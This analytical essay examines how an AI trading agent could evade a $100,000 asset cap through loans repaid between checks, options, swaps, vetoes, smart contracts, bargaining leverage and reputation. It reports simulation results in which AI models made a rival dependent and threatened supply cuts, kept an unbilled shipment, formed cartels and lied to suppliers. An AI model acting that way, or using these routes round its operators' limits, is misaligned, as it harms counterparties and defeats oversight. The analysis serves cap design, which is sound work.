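Month-end checks can miss a loan. Suppose the agent borrows $400,000 on 1 February, adds $100,000 of its own and buys $500,000 of tea. On the 21st it sells the tea for $515,000 and repays the bank with about $1,800 of interest. That leaves it roughly $113,200 and a week to shed the $13,200 above its $100,000 cap. If it does, it passes both a gross and a net check on 28 February. Without the loan, the same 3% margin would have earned it only $3,000.

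Software can greatly shorten the time between borrowing and repayment. ustack.app's *Agent Credit* describes a tool with which an agent can borrow one token, swap it for another, complete a transaction and potentially repay the debt in a single "atomic flow", in which either every step goes through or none does. If the debt is repaid within that flow, even an hourly check of balances would miss it.

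A record of transactions would show patterns that a balance does not. PYMNTS relays an example from Plaid, a company that connects lenders to people's bank data. Two consumers have the same income, average balance and number of overdrafts over 90 days. One overdrew once after an unusual expense and recovered on the next payday. Every two weeks, the other's loan repayments empty the account within a day of payday, and small transfers fill the gap. Plaid says that a model trained on the order and timing of payments cut default risk by 13.6% in early tests, at a 70% approval rate. The trading agent's company could likewise look at the agent's daily average, which in February would be about $400,000.

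### Who lends to agents

In April 2026 Bank of Bots, an American start-up, announced what it called the world's first loan issued to and managed by an AI agent. According to The Paypers, a payments news site, the agent applied for the loan, signed the agreement with its own cryptographic key and received the money in USDC, a digital token designed to be worth one dollar. Its human operator had passed the identity checks. The announcement doesn't give the size of the loan. *Bank of Bots Emerges from Stealth to Launch the First Financial Infrastructure* (FF News, 2026) adds that the lender relied only "partially" on the agent's payment record, but doesn't specify what else the lender considered.

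The company's instructions for agents describe a less independent borrower. ClawHub's *Bankofbots*, a page in a directory of add-ons for AI agents, describes a process where an administrator funds each request before the agent signs the terms. An agent can have at most five active loans, and a default blocks new borrowing for 90 days. A cap on the operator's total can also stop a request, and a kill switch freezes all borrowing. These are the vendor's rules, and they don't show how many loans it has made.

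Another product, Agent Credit, had already appeared on Product Hunt on 9 February as "the first credit line for agents" (*Agent Credit*, 2026). It uses the feature described on Aave's *Credit Delegation* page: a person approves another wallet to borrow up to a set amount of a given token, and the loan fails if it would expose that person's collateral to forced sale. According to ClawHub's *Agent Credit* listing, the debt builds up against the person's position, not the agent's.

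Agent Credit also lets the owner limit the size of each loan and set a safety margin for the collateral. Its scripts check both before borrowing. However, the agent has its own signing key, so if it bypassed the scripts and called Aave directly, only the approved total and Aave's rules would probably limit it. The owner can set the approved total to zero at any time, but this doesn't cancel what the agent has already borrowed.

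Some lenders pay for an agent's purchases directly instead of giving it money. ClawCredit, from the company t54, pays for online services on the agent's behalf and records a debt. The agent gets the data or computing it needs, but the borrowed money never enters its wallet, so an asset cap does not count it. ClawHub's *Claw Credit by t54* page flags the product as suspicious because it requests the agent's source code, system prompts and reasoning traces. Another ClawHub review warns that an agent could run up debt on its user's credit line.

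A flow limit can catch this kind of credit. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *How t54 built a trust layer with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* describes an Amazon payment service in which each session has a spending ceiling, and ClawCredit operates within it. The same t54 system has handled more than 20 million agent payments of $0.001 to $0.01 each, which implies a total of $20,000 to $200,000. The company doesn't say how much of that was on credit.

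Other published limits are small too. Moloc's *Agent Integration Guide* sets the limit for loans without collateral at $10 for a new agent and $750 after 500 repayments, with a maximum term of seven days. Moloc runs on a test network, so these loans don't involve real money. A hackathon project listed by Chainlink lets an agent borrow against its own deposit, up to $100 per transaction and $200 a day, with the owner approving each plan. In *Why Agents Shouldn't Borrow Money*, published in February 2026, an AI agent that blogs as George (2026) described trying to borrow from a service called Clawloan and getting an error. Clawloan held $71 in total and had never made a loan.

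George's post goes on to argue that agents should borrow outcomes, such as enough computing power to finish one task, so that they can't disappear with the cash. This would also limit what an agent could do with each loan, but it would make the loan harder to detect under an asset cap, because the agent would never hold any borrowed money.

Larger sums have been reported, but they don't measure lending to agents themselves. FinTech Global's *Natural lands $100m credit line for AI agent payments* (2026) reports that Natural, a payments company, has a credit facility of up to $100 million from the investment firm Upper90. Upper90 is lending to the company, which hasn't disclosed how much credit agents have used. DefiLlama's *The Return of Uncollateralised Lending in Crypto* puts active loans on collateralised platforms such as Aave at $19.8 billion, but that total covers all borrowers, who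 must already have assets to borrow there.

An agent's most ordinary form of credit is probably a person's credit card. Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card* gives the agent a virtual card on its owner's account. The owner must either approve each purchase or set a monthly limit, and is "ultimately responsible" for what the agent buys. Stripe and Ramp also offer virtual cards for agents (Fortune, 2026). Mastercard's *Agent Pay for Machines* lets a company fund an agent's spending limit from a credit facility.

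In nearly all these arrangements, a person or company is responsible for the debt. Digital Bytes' *AI agents now have on-chain credit scores* notes that no jurisdiction treats AI agents as legal persons. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's briefing on American rules, explains that someone who gives an agent their payment credentials is generally responsible to the bank for the payments it makes, even if it goes beyond its instructions. The law is much less settled on whether that person can recover the loss from the company that supplied the agent.

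### How bank regulators count credit

Bank regulators have had to deal with the same gap between what a balance sheet contains and what a credit line makes possible. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Leverage ratio*, an international standard, compares a bank's own capital with the total it could stand to lose on:

leverage ratio = Tier 1 capital/exposure measure

Tier 1 capital is mainly shareholders' money and retained profits. The ratio of Tier 1 capital to exposure must be at least 3%, so a bank with $3 of capital can have up to $100 of exposure. Exposure is generally measured gross, so banks may not subtract their debts from it or reduce it to account for collateral or loan guarantees.

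The standard also counts unused promises to lend. A bank multiplies the undrawn amount by a *conversion factor*, which is normally 40%. The factor falls to 10% if the bank can cancel the promise at any time without notice. A general guarantee of someone else's debt counts at 100%, as does an agreement to buy an asset later.

These rules measure the risk to the bank that makes the promise, while the trading agent receives the promise. We can still use the method by adding the converted value of the agent's credit lines to its gross assets. In every row of the table below, the agent has $100,000 of its own.

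| Position on the day of the check | Gross assets | Net assets | Gross assets plus converted credit lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $400,000 borrowed and spent on tea | $500,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| $400,000 undrawn, bank must lend | $100,000 | $100,000 | $260,000 |
| $400,000 undrawn, bank can cancel | $100,000 | $100,000 | $140,000 |

Counted this way, both undrawn lines breach the cap. To keep a $400,000 line that the bank can cancel, the agent would have to reduce its other assets to $60,000. If the bank must lend, the agent would be $60,000 over the cap even with no other assets. The method also counts the line used for the February loan if that line is still open at the end of the month, because repaying the loan restores the undrawn amount.

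The 40% factor makes more sense for a bank than for the agent. A bank's customers don't usually all draw their full limits at once, but one agent with a good use for $400,000 can draw the whole amount in a morning. If the cap is meant to limit what the agent could do, the cap's designer should count a dependable credit line at 100%. The 10% factor may also be too low. The Basel Committee tells supervisors to consider a higher figure where a bank would struggle to cancel a credit line in practice, and a supplier that relies on the agent's orders might be just as reluctant to cut off the agent's credit.

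A lender that decides on each request separately has promised much less than one that has committed to a credit line. The standard lets countries leave out some such arrangements, mostly for companies, if the bank charges no fee for them, keeps full control over each loan and checks the borrower's creditworthiness immediately before lending. Bank of Bots' procedure, in which an administrator has to fund each request, looks closer to this than to a committed credit line. An agent that expects approval still has more power than one that expects a refusal, but the designer can't find the amount in a contract.

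Only the counting method carries over to an asset cap, because the 3% minimum would allow an agent with $100,000 of its own to have more than $3.3 million of exposure. Banks must meet the minimum at all times but calculate their ratio at the end of each quarter, unless supervisors let them use more frequent figures such as daily averages. The Basel Committee warns supervisors to watch for transactions that shrink the exposure measure without reducing the borrowing behind it, including structures that move assets off the balance sheet. Bloomberg Government's *AI Hyperscalers' Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (March 2026) reported that officials at the Bank for International Settlements said the biggest data-centre operators were financing expansion through off-balance-sheet arrangements.

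### Would lenders limit the agent anyway?

A designer might decide not to count credit, on the grounds that nobody will lend much to an agent that can't own more than $100,000. Lenders look at the borrower's wealth, ask for collateral and attach conditions. National Law Review's *Lenders Beware* (2026) suggests that lenders require companies that depend heavily on AI to maintain risk controls, and that they consider requiring reports of serious model failures. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that banks have begun to block outside AI agents from customers' accounts. The tiny credit limits offered to agents in 2026 also support this view.

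The argument works reasonably well when the agent borrows on its own account. Suppose the trading agent's tea has a 10% chance of selling for half what it cost. If the agent has borrowed $400,000 and bought $500,000 of tea, the bad outcome leaves $250,000 and the bank loses $150,000, ignoring interest. If it has borrowed only $100,000, the bad outcome leaves exactly enough to repay the loan. A cautious bank would therefore stop at around $100,000, and the agent's cap would indirectly limit its credit.

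If the company is worth $10 million and guarantees the debt, the bank can lend the full $400,000 and expect repayment whatever happens to the tea. The bank then has little reason to ask how the agent trades or whether the agent has a cap. In the bad outcome, the company loses the agent's $100,000 and pays the bank another $150,000, so a cap meant to limit its loss to $100,000 has allowed a loss of $250,000. The company's wealth now limits how much the agent can borrow. Under the Basel rules, a bank that gave the same guarantee would have to count it at its full $400,000.

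Much of the credit available to agents in 2026 already works this way. A Robinhood card relies on the cardholder's credit. With delegated borrowing on Aave, the owner is "essentially co-signing a loan", as CoinDesk's *No Collateral Required* put it when the feature was new. The objection is therefore weakest for the credit that agents can get most easily.

A defender of the objection could reply that guarantors have good reason to be careful. *The Agent Economy* (2026) predicts that if an agent's creator or operator bears full liability, they will keep tight control of it. Robinhood's monthly limits and Aave's approved amounts let them do this. A company that knows it is being asked to guarantee $400,000 can refuse to sign, or sign and add that amount to what it counts.

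But a principal can end up backing a debt without deciding to. Goodwin explains that under American credit card rules, a payment can count as authorised if the agent merely appeared to have authority. In a survey of 2,304 American consumers for PYMNTS Intelligence's *Giving AI Credit*, 49% said they would let an AI agent complete and submit a credit application in their name if they gave the final approval. A supplier might also extend credit to a shop's agent simply because it expects the well-known company behind the agent to pay rather than risk a public dispute, and the company would then have no guarantee to count.

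Even a careful lender sets credit limits to reduce its own losses, not to limit the agent's influence. A sensible lender will offer more credit to an agent that trades well and always repays, because lending to it is less risky. These limits would therefore loosen as the agent became more capable, while a cap set for safety would need to hold.

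## Contracts and options

A contract can give an agent a say over things that still belong to someone else, often for a small part of what they are worth. The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), treated ownership as the right to decide whatever no contract has already settled about an asset. Each clause an owner signs moves one of those decisions to another party. If a farmer agrees to sell the trading agent his spring tea harvest at a fixed price, he can no longer sell it to anyone else. But he still owns the land and the tea, so a checker adding up the agent's cash, goods and securities will find nothing new.

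### An option on $200,000 of tea

An *option* is a right, but not an obligation, to buy or sell something at a fixed price until a certain date. Suppose the trading agent has $100,000 in cash. It pays an importer $5,000 for the right to buy a shipment of tea for $200,000, about its current market price, at any time until the end of June. If the agent never buys the tea, it doesn't get the $5,000 back. The importer still owns the tea but has to hold it for the agent until July.

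Under the company's rule, the agent now has $95,000, because a private right to buy tea is not cash, goods or a security. If the company starts to record contracts at the price the agent paid, the books will show $5,000 for the option, and the total will be $100,000 again.

By May, the shipment would sell for $260,000, so the right to buy it for $200,000 is worth about $60,000. After subtracting the $5,000 the agent paid for that right, the gain is about $55,000. If the agent had spent the $5,000 on tea in February instead, it would have gained $1,500.

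The agent doesn't have $200,000, so it can't buy the shipment and keep it. It could sell the right to another trader for about $60,000, or find a customer who pays $260,000 up front and use that money to pay the importer. Either way, it ends up with $155,000 in cash and has to get rid of $55,000 before the next check. The cap takes away the profit, but for three months the agent could decide who would get a shipment worth twice its cap.

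A company can count the option at the price paid for it, at what it would sell for today, or at its *exposure*. Exposure is the full value of the goods on which the agent stands to gain or lose.

| What the shipment would sell for | Price paid | Market value of the option | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000, on the day of purchase | $5,000 | $5,000 | $200,000 |
| $260,000 | $5,000 | about $60,000 | $260,000 |
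| $150,000 | $5,000 | close to zero | $150,000 |

Counting an option at the price paid for it is simple to audit but easy to get around. The agent could spend its whole $100,000 on twenty such options, covering $4 million of tea, and stay within the cap. If it persuaded an importer to grant an option for free, that option would not count toward the cap at all.

If the cap used market value, it would count the rise in May, and the agent would be $55,000 over. On the day of purchase, though, the market value is the same $5,000 the agent paid, because an option's price depends on how likely it is to pay off and by how much. The twenty options would pass this check too. Private contracts also rarely have a market price, so someone has to estimate one, and the agent may know more about the tea than the person checking the estimate.

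Exposure counts the full $200,000 from the first day, although the agent can lose only $5,000. Traders often adjust for this with an option's *delta*, the amount its value changes when the price of the goods changes by a dollar. The delta is about one half when the goods sell for close to the fixed price, so the shipment would count as $100,000 in February. It approaches 1 as the price rises well above that, so by May nearly all of the $260,000 would count.

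Delta is a good guide to how much price changes affect the agent, but it doesn't measure the agent's power well. An option with a delta of one half still lets the agent buy the whole shipment.

The right method therefore depends on why the company set the cap. If the company wants to limit its losses, the price paid is the right figure for an option the agent has bought, because that is the most the company can lose on it. If the company wants to keep the agent's influence small, it needs the unadjusted exposure. A single total can't serve both purposes, and the two figures here differ by a factor of forty.

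### Control that has no price

A lease lets the holder use an asset immediately. Many leases also let the tenant renew, which can make their length hard to determine. Accounting rules put leases of more than a year on the balance sheet, but they count a renewal period only if the tenant is reasonably certain to renew. Suppose the trading agent rents a warehouse for one year at $2,000 a month and may renew nine times at the same rent. If renewal isn't reasonably certain, the company can leave the lease off its balance sheet. The agent can then keep the building for ten years, though it has committed the company to only $24,000.

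An exclusive supply contract affects what other people can get. Suppose one estate grows a tea that three café chains in a city all want, and it agrees to sell to nobody else in the city if the agent orders at least $8,000 a month. The agent never needs to hold more than $8,000 of the tea, yet all three chains have to buy it from the agent. A careful checker might count the contract's cost for the year, $96,000 in promised orders, but that figure doesn't measure how much the cafés need the tea. American courts can strike down exclusive contracts that shut rivals out of a substantial share of a market, but a contract with one tea estate is unlikely to do that.

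A right of first refusal differs from an option because the owner decides whether to sell and an outsider sets the price, which the holder may only match. If tea becomes more expensive, so does the offer, and the holder gains nothing from the rise. Its exposure is therefore zero, but the right can still change who buys. An outsider has to spend money inspecting the harvest before bidding, and it knows that the agent will match any bid that turns out to be a bargain, so it will mostly win when it has offered too much. Some outsiders will not bid, and the agent may then get the harvest cheaply without invoking its right.

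Vetoes can cost even less. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel for $14.9 billion in June 2025, the American government obtained a single "golden share". Without the president's consent, the company can't move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name or close certain plants early. As an investment, that share would be worth very little. The trading agent might get a similar veto on a small scale, for instance by placing a large first order with a supplier that promised in return not to sell its business to a competitor without the agent's agreement.

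An agent with a limited goal has particular reason to want vetoes, because a veto lets it rule out an outcome, and that is the kind of power Tarsney's easy-to-please agent prefers. For an agent that wants $100,000 and no more, blocking the sale of its only supplier may be worth more than a chance to make $55,000 on tea.

### Swaps and the fall of Archegos

In a *total return swap*, a bank pays its client whatever an asset gains over a period, and the client pays the bank whatever the asset loses, plus a fee much like interest. The client never has to buy the asset. Suppose the trading agent enters a swap on $400,000 of tea and puts down a deposit, or *margin*, of $80,000. If tea rises by 10%, the bank owes the agent $40,000 before the fee. At signing, the swap is worth about zero to both sides, and the margin still belongs to the agent. The agent's holdings therefore still count as $100,000,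 whether measured by price paid or by market value, even though a 25% fall in the price of tea would wipe out everything it has.

Archegos Capital Management, which invested the trader Bill Hwang's fortune, did this with shares. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Archegos had about $36 billion of its own at its peak in March 2021 and about $160 billion of exposure. Most of the exposure came from swaps with several large banks.

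American law generally requires anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to disclose it. The swaps kept Archegos out of those disclosures because the banks owned the shares, which they had bought to cover what they might owe. Prosecutors said Archegos's positions came to more than half of the freely traded shares of the media company ViacomCBS. The swaps gave Archegos influence over the share price but no votes. Each new swap led a bank to buy more shares, which pushed up the price. The earlier swaps then gained value, and Archegos could use the gains as margin for new ones.

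No bank could see what the others had agreed with Archegos. In late March, ViacomCBS announced a sale of new stock and its shares fell. Archegos couldn't supply the extra margin the banks demanded, so the banks sold the shares they held. Together they lost more than $10 billion, including about $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse. A jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation in 2024, and the case included evidence that Archegos had lied to banks about its positions. Better audits might catch lies like these. But the swaps were an ordinary product, and an honest and complete list of what Archegos owned would still have omitted most of its exposure.

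In 2022, the SEC proposed treating some holders of cash-settled derivatives as owners of the underlying shares. In 2023, it dropped the proposal and issued guidance on when existing rules apply to such holders.

### Position limits

Commodity markets have long used *position limits* to restrict large exposures. A position limit caps how much of one commodity a trader may control through contracts, regardless of what the trader owns or paid. Congress authorised federal limits in 1936, after a long history of attempts to corner grain markets. A trader corners a market by holding contracts for so much of a commodity that those who must deliver it can get it only on the trader's terms.

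The Commodity Futures Trading Commission limits speculative positions in 25 commodities. As delivery approaches, for example, a speculator may hold no more than 1,200 corn contracts of 5,000 bushels each, or 6 million bushels. Options count towards the limit after adjustment for delta. The Commission generally adds together accounts under common control, which makes it harder to get around a limit by splitting a position. It also has exemptions for genuine hedges. If the trading agent had already promised a café chain the tea covered by its option for $210,000, the option would protect the agent against a rise in price, but a plain count of exposure would still count the option against it.

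None of this would have stopped Archegos. In 2010 Congress gave the SEC the power to limit positions in swaps on single stocks, but the SEC had not set any such limit by the time Archegos collapsed in 2021.

The company could adopt the method by limiting its agent to $150,000 of tea, counting both what it owns and what it has a right to buy. This would rule out the $200,000 option on the first day, without estimating the option's price. But somebody has to name the commodity beforehand. The federal list includes coffee but not tea, so a trader at the limit in coffee could turn to tea. The method does not cover exclusive contracts and vetoes at all, because they have no quantity to add up.

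### Whether the agent's contract binds the company

The importer might refuse to hand over the tea in May, when it is worth $60,000 more than the fixed price. An AI agent can't sue, so the value of its option depends on whether the company can enforce it. The importer also needs to know that the company will honour what the agent signs.

American law makes it fairly easy to form contracts through software. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, provides that "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person was aware of the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act adds that the program's action must be legally attributable to whoever it would bind.

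It is less clear when that condition holds. Under ordinary agency law, a principal is bound by what it authorised an agent to do, and by what it led the other side to reasonably believe it had authorised. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of American law, classes computer programs as tools. A court can therefore treat everything the program does as the act of its user, or it can apply the rules for human agents by analogy. These approaches could give different results when a program does something its user had forbidden.

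Courts elsewhere have upheld plainly unreasonable deals. In 2017, after a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, a trading program belonging to the firm B2C2 sold ether for about 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades, which Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 was a breach of contract. Because the programs had done only what their programmers wrote, the judges asked what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the software, and found that he had not set out to exploit anyone's mistake. That test suits programs with fixed rules, but nobody writes a language model's offers in advance, so there may be no programmer whose knowledge would decide the case.

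In a small 2024 case, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The passenger won on negligent misrepresentation, so the decision doesn't establish that a chatbot can sign contracts for an airline, but it does make it harder for a company to deny responsibility for what its software tells people.

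If the company has to honour the agent's contracts, the company's wealth backs them, as it would back a loan the company had guaranteed. The company can reduce this risk by telling counterparties what the agent may sign. An importer who knows that the agent's authority is limited to payments of $10,000 can't reasonably rely on that authority for a $200,000 purchase. The $5,000 option would still fall within the limit, so the notice should refer to the value of the goods as well as the payment. An agent that ran its own company could sign in that company's name.

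### Contracts that run without a court

A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain that can hold digital tokens and release them when set conditions are met. It lets an agent make a binding deal with someone who would never sue, or whom it could not sue. Suppose a warehouse issues a token that entitles its holder to the importer's tea. The option could then work like this:

1. The importer deposits the token in the smart contract.
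2. The agent pays the importer $5,000.
3. Until the end of June, the program will release the token to the agent if the agent pays $200,000, and it won't release the token to anyone else.
4. If the agent hasn't paid by then, the program returns the token to the importer.

The importer can't back out in May, and the program works the same whether or not the agent is a legal person. The agent may not need a customer with money up front. If the token trades on the same blockchain and a lender has enough funds, the agent could borrow $200,000, buy the token, sell it for $260,000 and repay the loan in one all-or-nothing transaction, which no check of balances would catch.

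The program controls only the tokens people deposit. If the warehouse burns down or refuses to recognise the token, the agent still needs a court. Any condition about the outside world, such as the price of tea, also depends on a data feed that could be wrong. The results are not always final, either. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contracts, and drained ether worth more than $50 million. Most of the Ethereum network then agreed to change the ledger and give the money back.

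Smart contracts also make it harder to say what an agent owns, because the program may belong to nobody. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), an American appeals court held that smart contracts which nobody can alter are not property under sanctions law, because nobody can own or control them. An agent could write such a program and be its only beneficiary, and a cap on what the agent owns might not cover it.

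### Making a rival dependent

*Bargaining leverage* is the ability to get better terms because the other side would lose a lot without a deal. Unlike the contracts above, which all give the agent a right to something, it doesn't require such a right. One way to gain it is to make the other side dependent.

Suppose an agent with a vending machine offers a rival cans of cola at $0.90 each. The rival sells 1,000 cans a month at $1.50 and has been paying its supplier $1.00 a can, so it accepts. Its account with the old supplier lapses, and finding another would take two weeks. If the agent stops deliveries, the rival loses 500 sales and $300 of profit, while the agent, which makes five cents on each can, loses $25. The rival would be better off accepting any demand that costs it less than $300, including a demand to raise its prices.

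A checker would find no contract to record, because each sale was complete once the rival paid, so the price paid, the market value and the exposure are all zero. The agent's leverage comes from the rival's lack of alternatives, and it disappears when the rival finds another supplier, whatever the agent does.

AI agents have tried this in a simulation by Andon Labs, the company behind Luna's shop. In the company's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year, and its score is its bank balance at the end. Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents in the same location, each with its own machine. They can email and trade with one another, and customers almost always choose the cheapest product. Andon Labs tells each agent to maximise its profits relative to the others, and that only the most profitable agents will continue operating after a year and the rest will be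 shut down.

The clearest case involved an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In section 4.2.4 of the model's system card, a report on its capabilities and safety tests, Anthropic relays Andon Labs' finding that the model turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off supply to dictate the competitor's prices. The model also knowingly kept a duplicate shipment that the supplier had not billed it for. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which it competed against, did neither.

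The system card doesn't give the number of runs, so the finding shows that the model could devise this strategy, but not how often it would. Anthropic stresses that the test was entirely simulated and regrets that Andon Labs could not test the final model. It expects the final model to do at least modestly better, because that model scored somewhat higher in internal tests on traits such as concern for others. But most of those tests don't combine long runs with several agents, which is why Anthropic values the outside result.

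Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) describes a similar plan by a later model, Claude Fable 5. The model saw a chance to profit from a competitor while "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Andon Labs calls this a plan to dictate the competitor's pricing and doesn't report that the model carried it out.

The Arena results for Fable 5 come from five runs against Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5 finished last, so its interest in controlling rivals didn't help it outperform them. It was also the only model to propose fixing prices. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. A cartel gives its members influence over each other's prices, though no American court would enforce the agreement.

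Andon Labs warns against concluding too much from a single evaluation. Fable 5 often reasoned that it was in a simulation and that its actions hurt nobody, so it might behave differently with a real competitor. But in one run, it described price-fixing as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation" and later proposed it.

These agents had no cap. Andon Labs told them to make as much money as possible, and a dependent customer helped their score only if it brought in cash before the year ended. A capped agent, by contrast, could keep the customer but not the extra cash. As with Luna, the experiments show that a model can find a way to gain this kind of power, but not that a capped agent would use it.

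The source of an agent's leverage matters to someone designing a cap. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model frequently threatened price wars, and told one group of rivals that it and an ally had far deeper reserves and could outlast the weakest of them. A cap on cash would weaken such a threat, but would do much less against a threat to stop deliveries, which costs the agent $25 to carry out in the cola example.

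The tendency has not grown steadily from one model to the next. The same post from May listed using supply to dictate a rival's prices among the practices of Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview as a group, but found no such behaviour in Opus 4.8. Fable 5's plan followed in June. In the next round, Claude Opus 5 competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 positioned itself as a wholesaler and used discounts and pricing pressure against the others, but doesn't mention a threat to cut off supply.

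Vending Times also credits Opus 5 with the highest balance in that competition, $11,182, but on Andon Labs' leaderboard that figure is for the model running a machine alone. GPT-5.6 Sol won the Arena round, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), which also reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals. Agents could complain to management, but every message got the same automated reply and nobody intervened. A real supplier that threatened its customers might face regulatory action or a lawsuit.

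The latest of these results come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026), which covers four Arena games. None of the three models colluded in them. Opus 5.5 considered fixing prices about thirty times and rejected the idea each time. The post's overview of the models' conduct mentions no attempt to make a rival dependent, although four games are too few to rule out such attempts.

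All three models lied to suppliers, which is another way to gain bargaining leverage. A supplier offers better terms if it believes the buyer can go elsewhere, whether or not that is true. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. Opus 5.5 then told a competing supplier that it was currently paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price.

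## Reputation and goodwill

Opus 5.5 got cheaper soda by inventing a price, but a supplier that found out would be slower to believe its next email. An agent's *reputation* is what others expect of it because of its past conduct. *Goodwill* is their readiness to deal with it or favour it for the same reason. A supplier may be sure that the trading agent will pay on time but still sell the last crate of tea to a buyer it likes better.

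An agent's reputation is different from fame and from trust in its maker. Newspapers in several countries have covered Luna, but its shop was still losing money in September. Andon Labs guarantees the wages of Luna's two workers, so they can take the job without trusting Luna. As a rough test, a reputation is the agent's own if people would still offer the agent the same terms after another company took it over.

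### What a good name is worth

Suppose people who trust the trading agent give it better terms, worth g dollars a month. If it cheats one of them, everyone finds out and the better terms end for good the following month. The agent multiplies the value of income by δ, a number between 0 and 1, for each month it has to wait. This allows for interest and for the chance that the business closes. Honest dealing pays if

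δg/(1 − δ) ≥ one-time gain from cheating

The left side is the sum of all the future income the agent would lose, δg + δ²g + δ³g and so on. If g is $1,000 and δ is 0.99, the sum is $99,000. An agent with $100,000 of counted assets therefore has almost as much again at stake in its reputation, all of it uncounted. The figure depends heavily on δ. If the business also has a 5% chance of closing each month, δ falls to about 0.94 and the amount at stake to about $15,800.

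Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler used this reasoning in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) to explain why firms deliver quality that no court would enforce. Customers pay somewhat more than the goods cost to make, and a firm that cheats loses that extra income. Firms compete for these customers partly by spending on signs and advertising that would be worthless if the customers left, which shows that the firms have something to lose. A capped agent that spends this way also turns cash that counts towards the cap into reputation that doesn't.

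The formula assumes that trading has no known end. If everyone knows it will stop in December, the agent loses no future business by cheating that month. Customers who expect this have no reason to reward honesty in November, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) that a little doubt can prevent this. In their model, a chain store faces possible rivals in one town after another, and fighting a rival costs it more than sharing the market. If rivals see even a small chance that the store is the kind that always fights, an ordinary store gains by pretending to be that kind until near the end, because later rivals then stay away.

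The store has a reputation for toughness, not honesty. An agent that had once lost $25 by stopping a customer's deliveries might likewise find that nobody tested its next threat.

An agent that values its assets only up to $100,000 gains little by cheating once it has that much, and another $1,000 a month is useful to it only as protection against losses. But if it is $5,000 short on the day of a check, the $5,000 it could take by cheating a customer has full value to it. The future income it would put at risk may come in months when it already has $100,000 and has little use for more.

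### Why the accounts leave it out

Under International Accounting Standard 38 (IAS 38), which covers assets without physical form, a firm's balance sheet may not include goodwill that the firm has built itself. According to the standard, such goodwill is not an identifiable resource that the firm controls and whose cost it can measure reliably. Customers are free to leave, and nobody can separate what the firm spent on earning their loyalty from what it spent on running the business. The balance sheet also may not include brands and customer lists that the firm has developed itself.

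Goodwill appears on the books when someone buys the whole business. If a buyer pays $180,000 for a firm whose identifiable assets, less its debts, are worth $100,000, the buyer records $80,000 of goodwill that was not on the seller's books before the sale.

These rules protect investors from managers who might overvalue their own company's reputation. They work badly for an asset cap, because an agent can benefit from its customers' willingness to help without controlling them. In February the trading agent could give away its surplus $8,000 as discounts to the cafés it supplies. It would pass the check with exactly $100,000, and in March the cafés might be more willing to pay in advance.

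### Public ratings for AI agents

Agents that have never dealt with each other need some record of past conduct. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard for keeping one on a blockchain. It has three registries, for agents' identities, feedback from their clients, and independent checks of their work. The draft recommends stronger evidence when more is at risk, so a medical diagnosis would call for more than a pizza order.

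The system went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every identity and feedback entry on three blockchains up to 13 May, with more than 170,000 agents and 150,000 feedback records. It also looks for "Sybil" reviewers, accounts that pose as independent but act together.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
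| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The registry stops an agent's owner and operators from rating it, but they can rate it from other accounts. The August 2025 draft also let clients leave feedback only if the agent had authorised them when it accepted the task. That would have made fake reviews of a rival harder, though an agent could still have authorised its friends. Reviewers also choose what their numbers measure, so an average can mix the share of time a service was running with the share of tasks it completed.

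More than 98% of the feedback records have no proof of payment or link to a task, so a reader can't tell whether the reviewer ever dealt with the agent. *AgentValve* (2026), which proposes a way to authorise payments in such markets, draws on the same measurements. On each blockchain, a single top rating lifts the median rated agent above a score of 90. A buyer that relies on the score when paying could lose any amount, because the registry doesn't limit what a good score can unlock.

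Cheap fake reputations also undermine the incentive to deal honestly. An agent that cheats loses either the future income from its reputation or the cost of building a new one, whichever is less. If a convincing replacement costs five cents, the agent loses only five cents by cheating, and the $99,000 no longer deters it.

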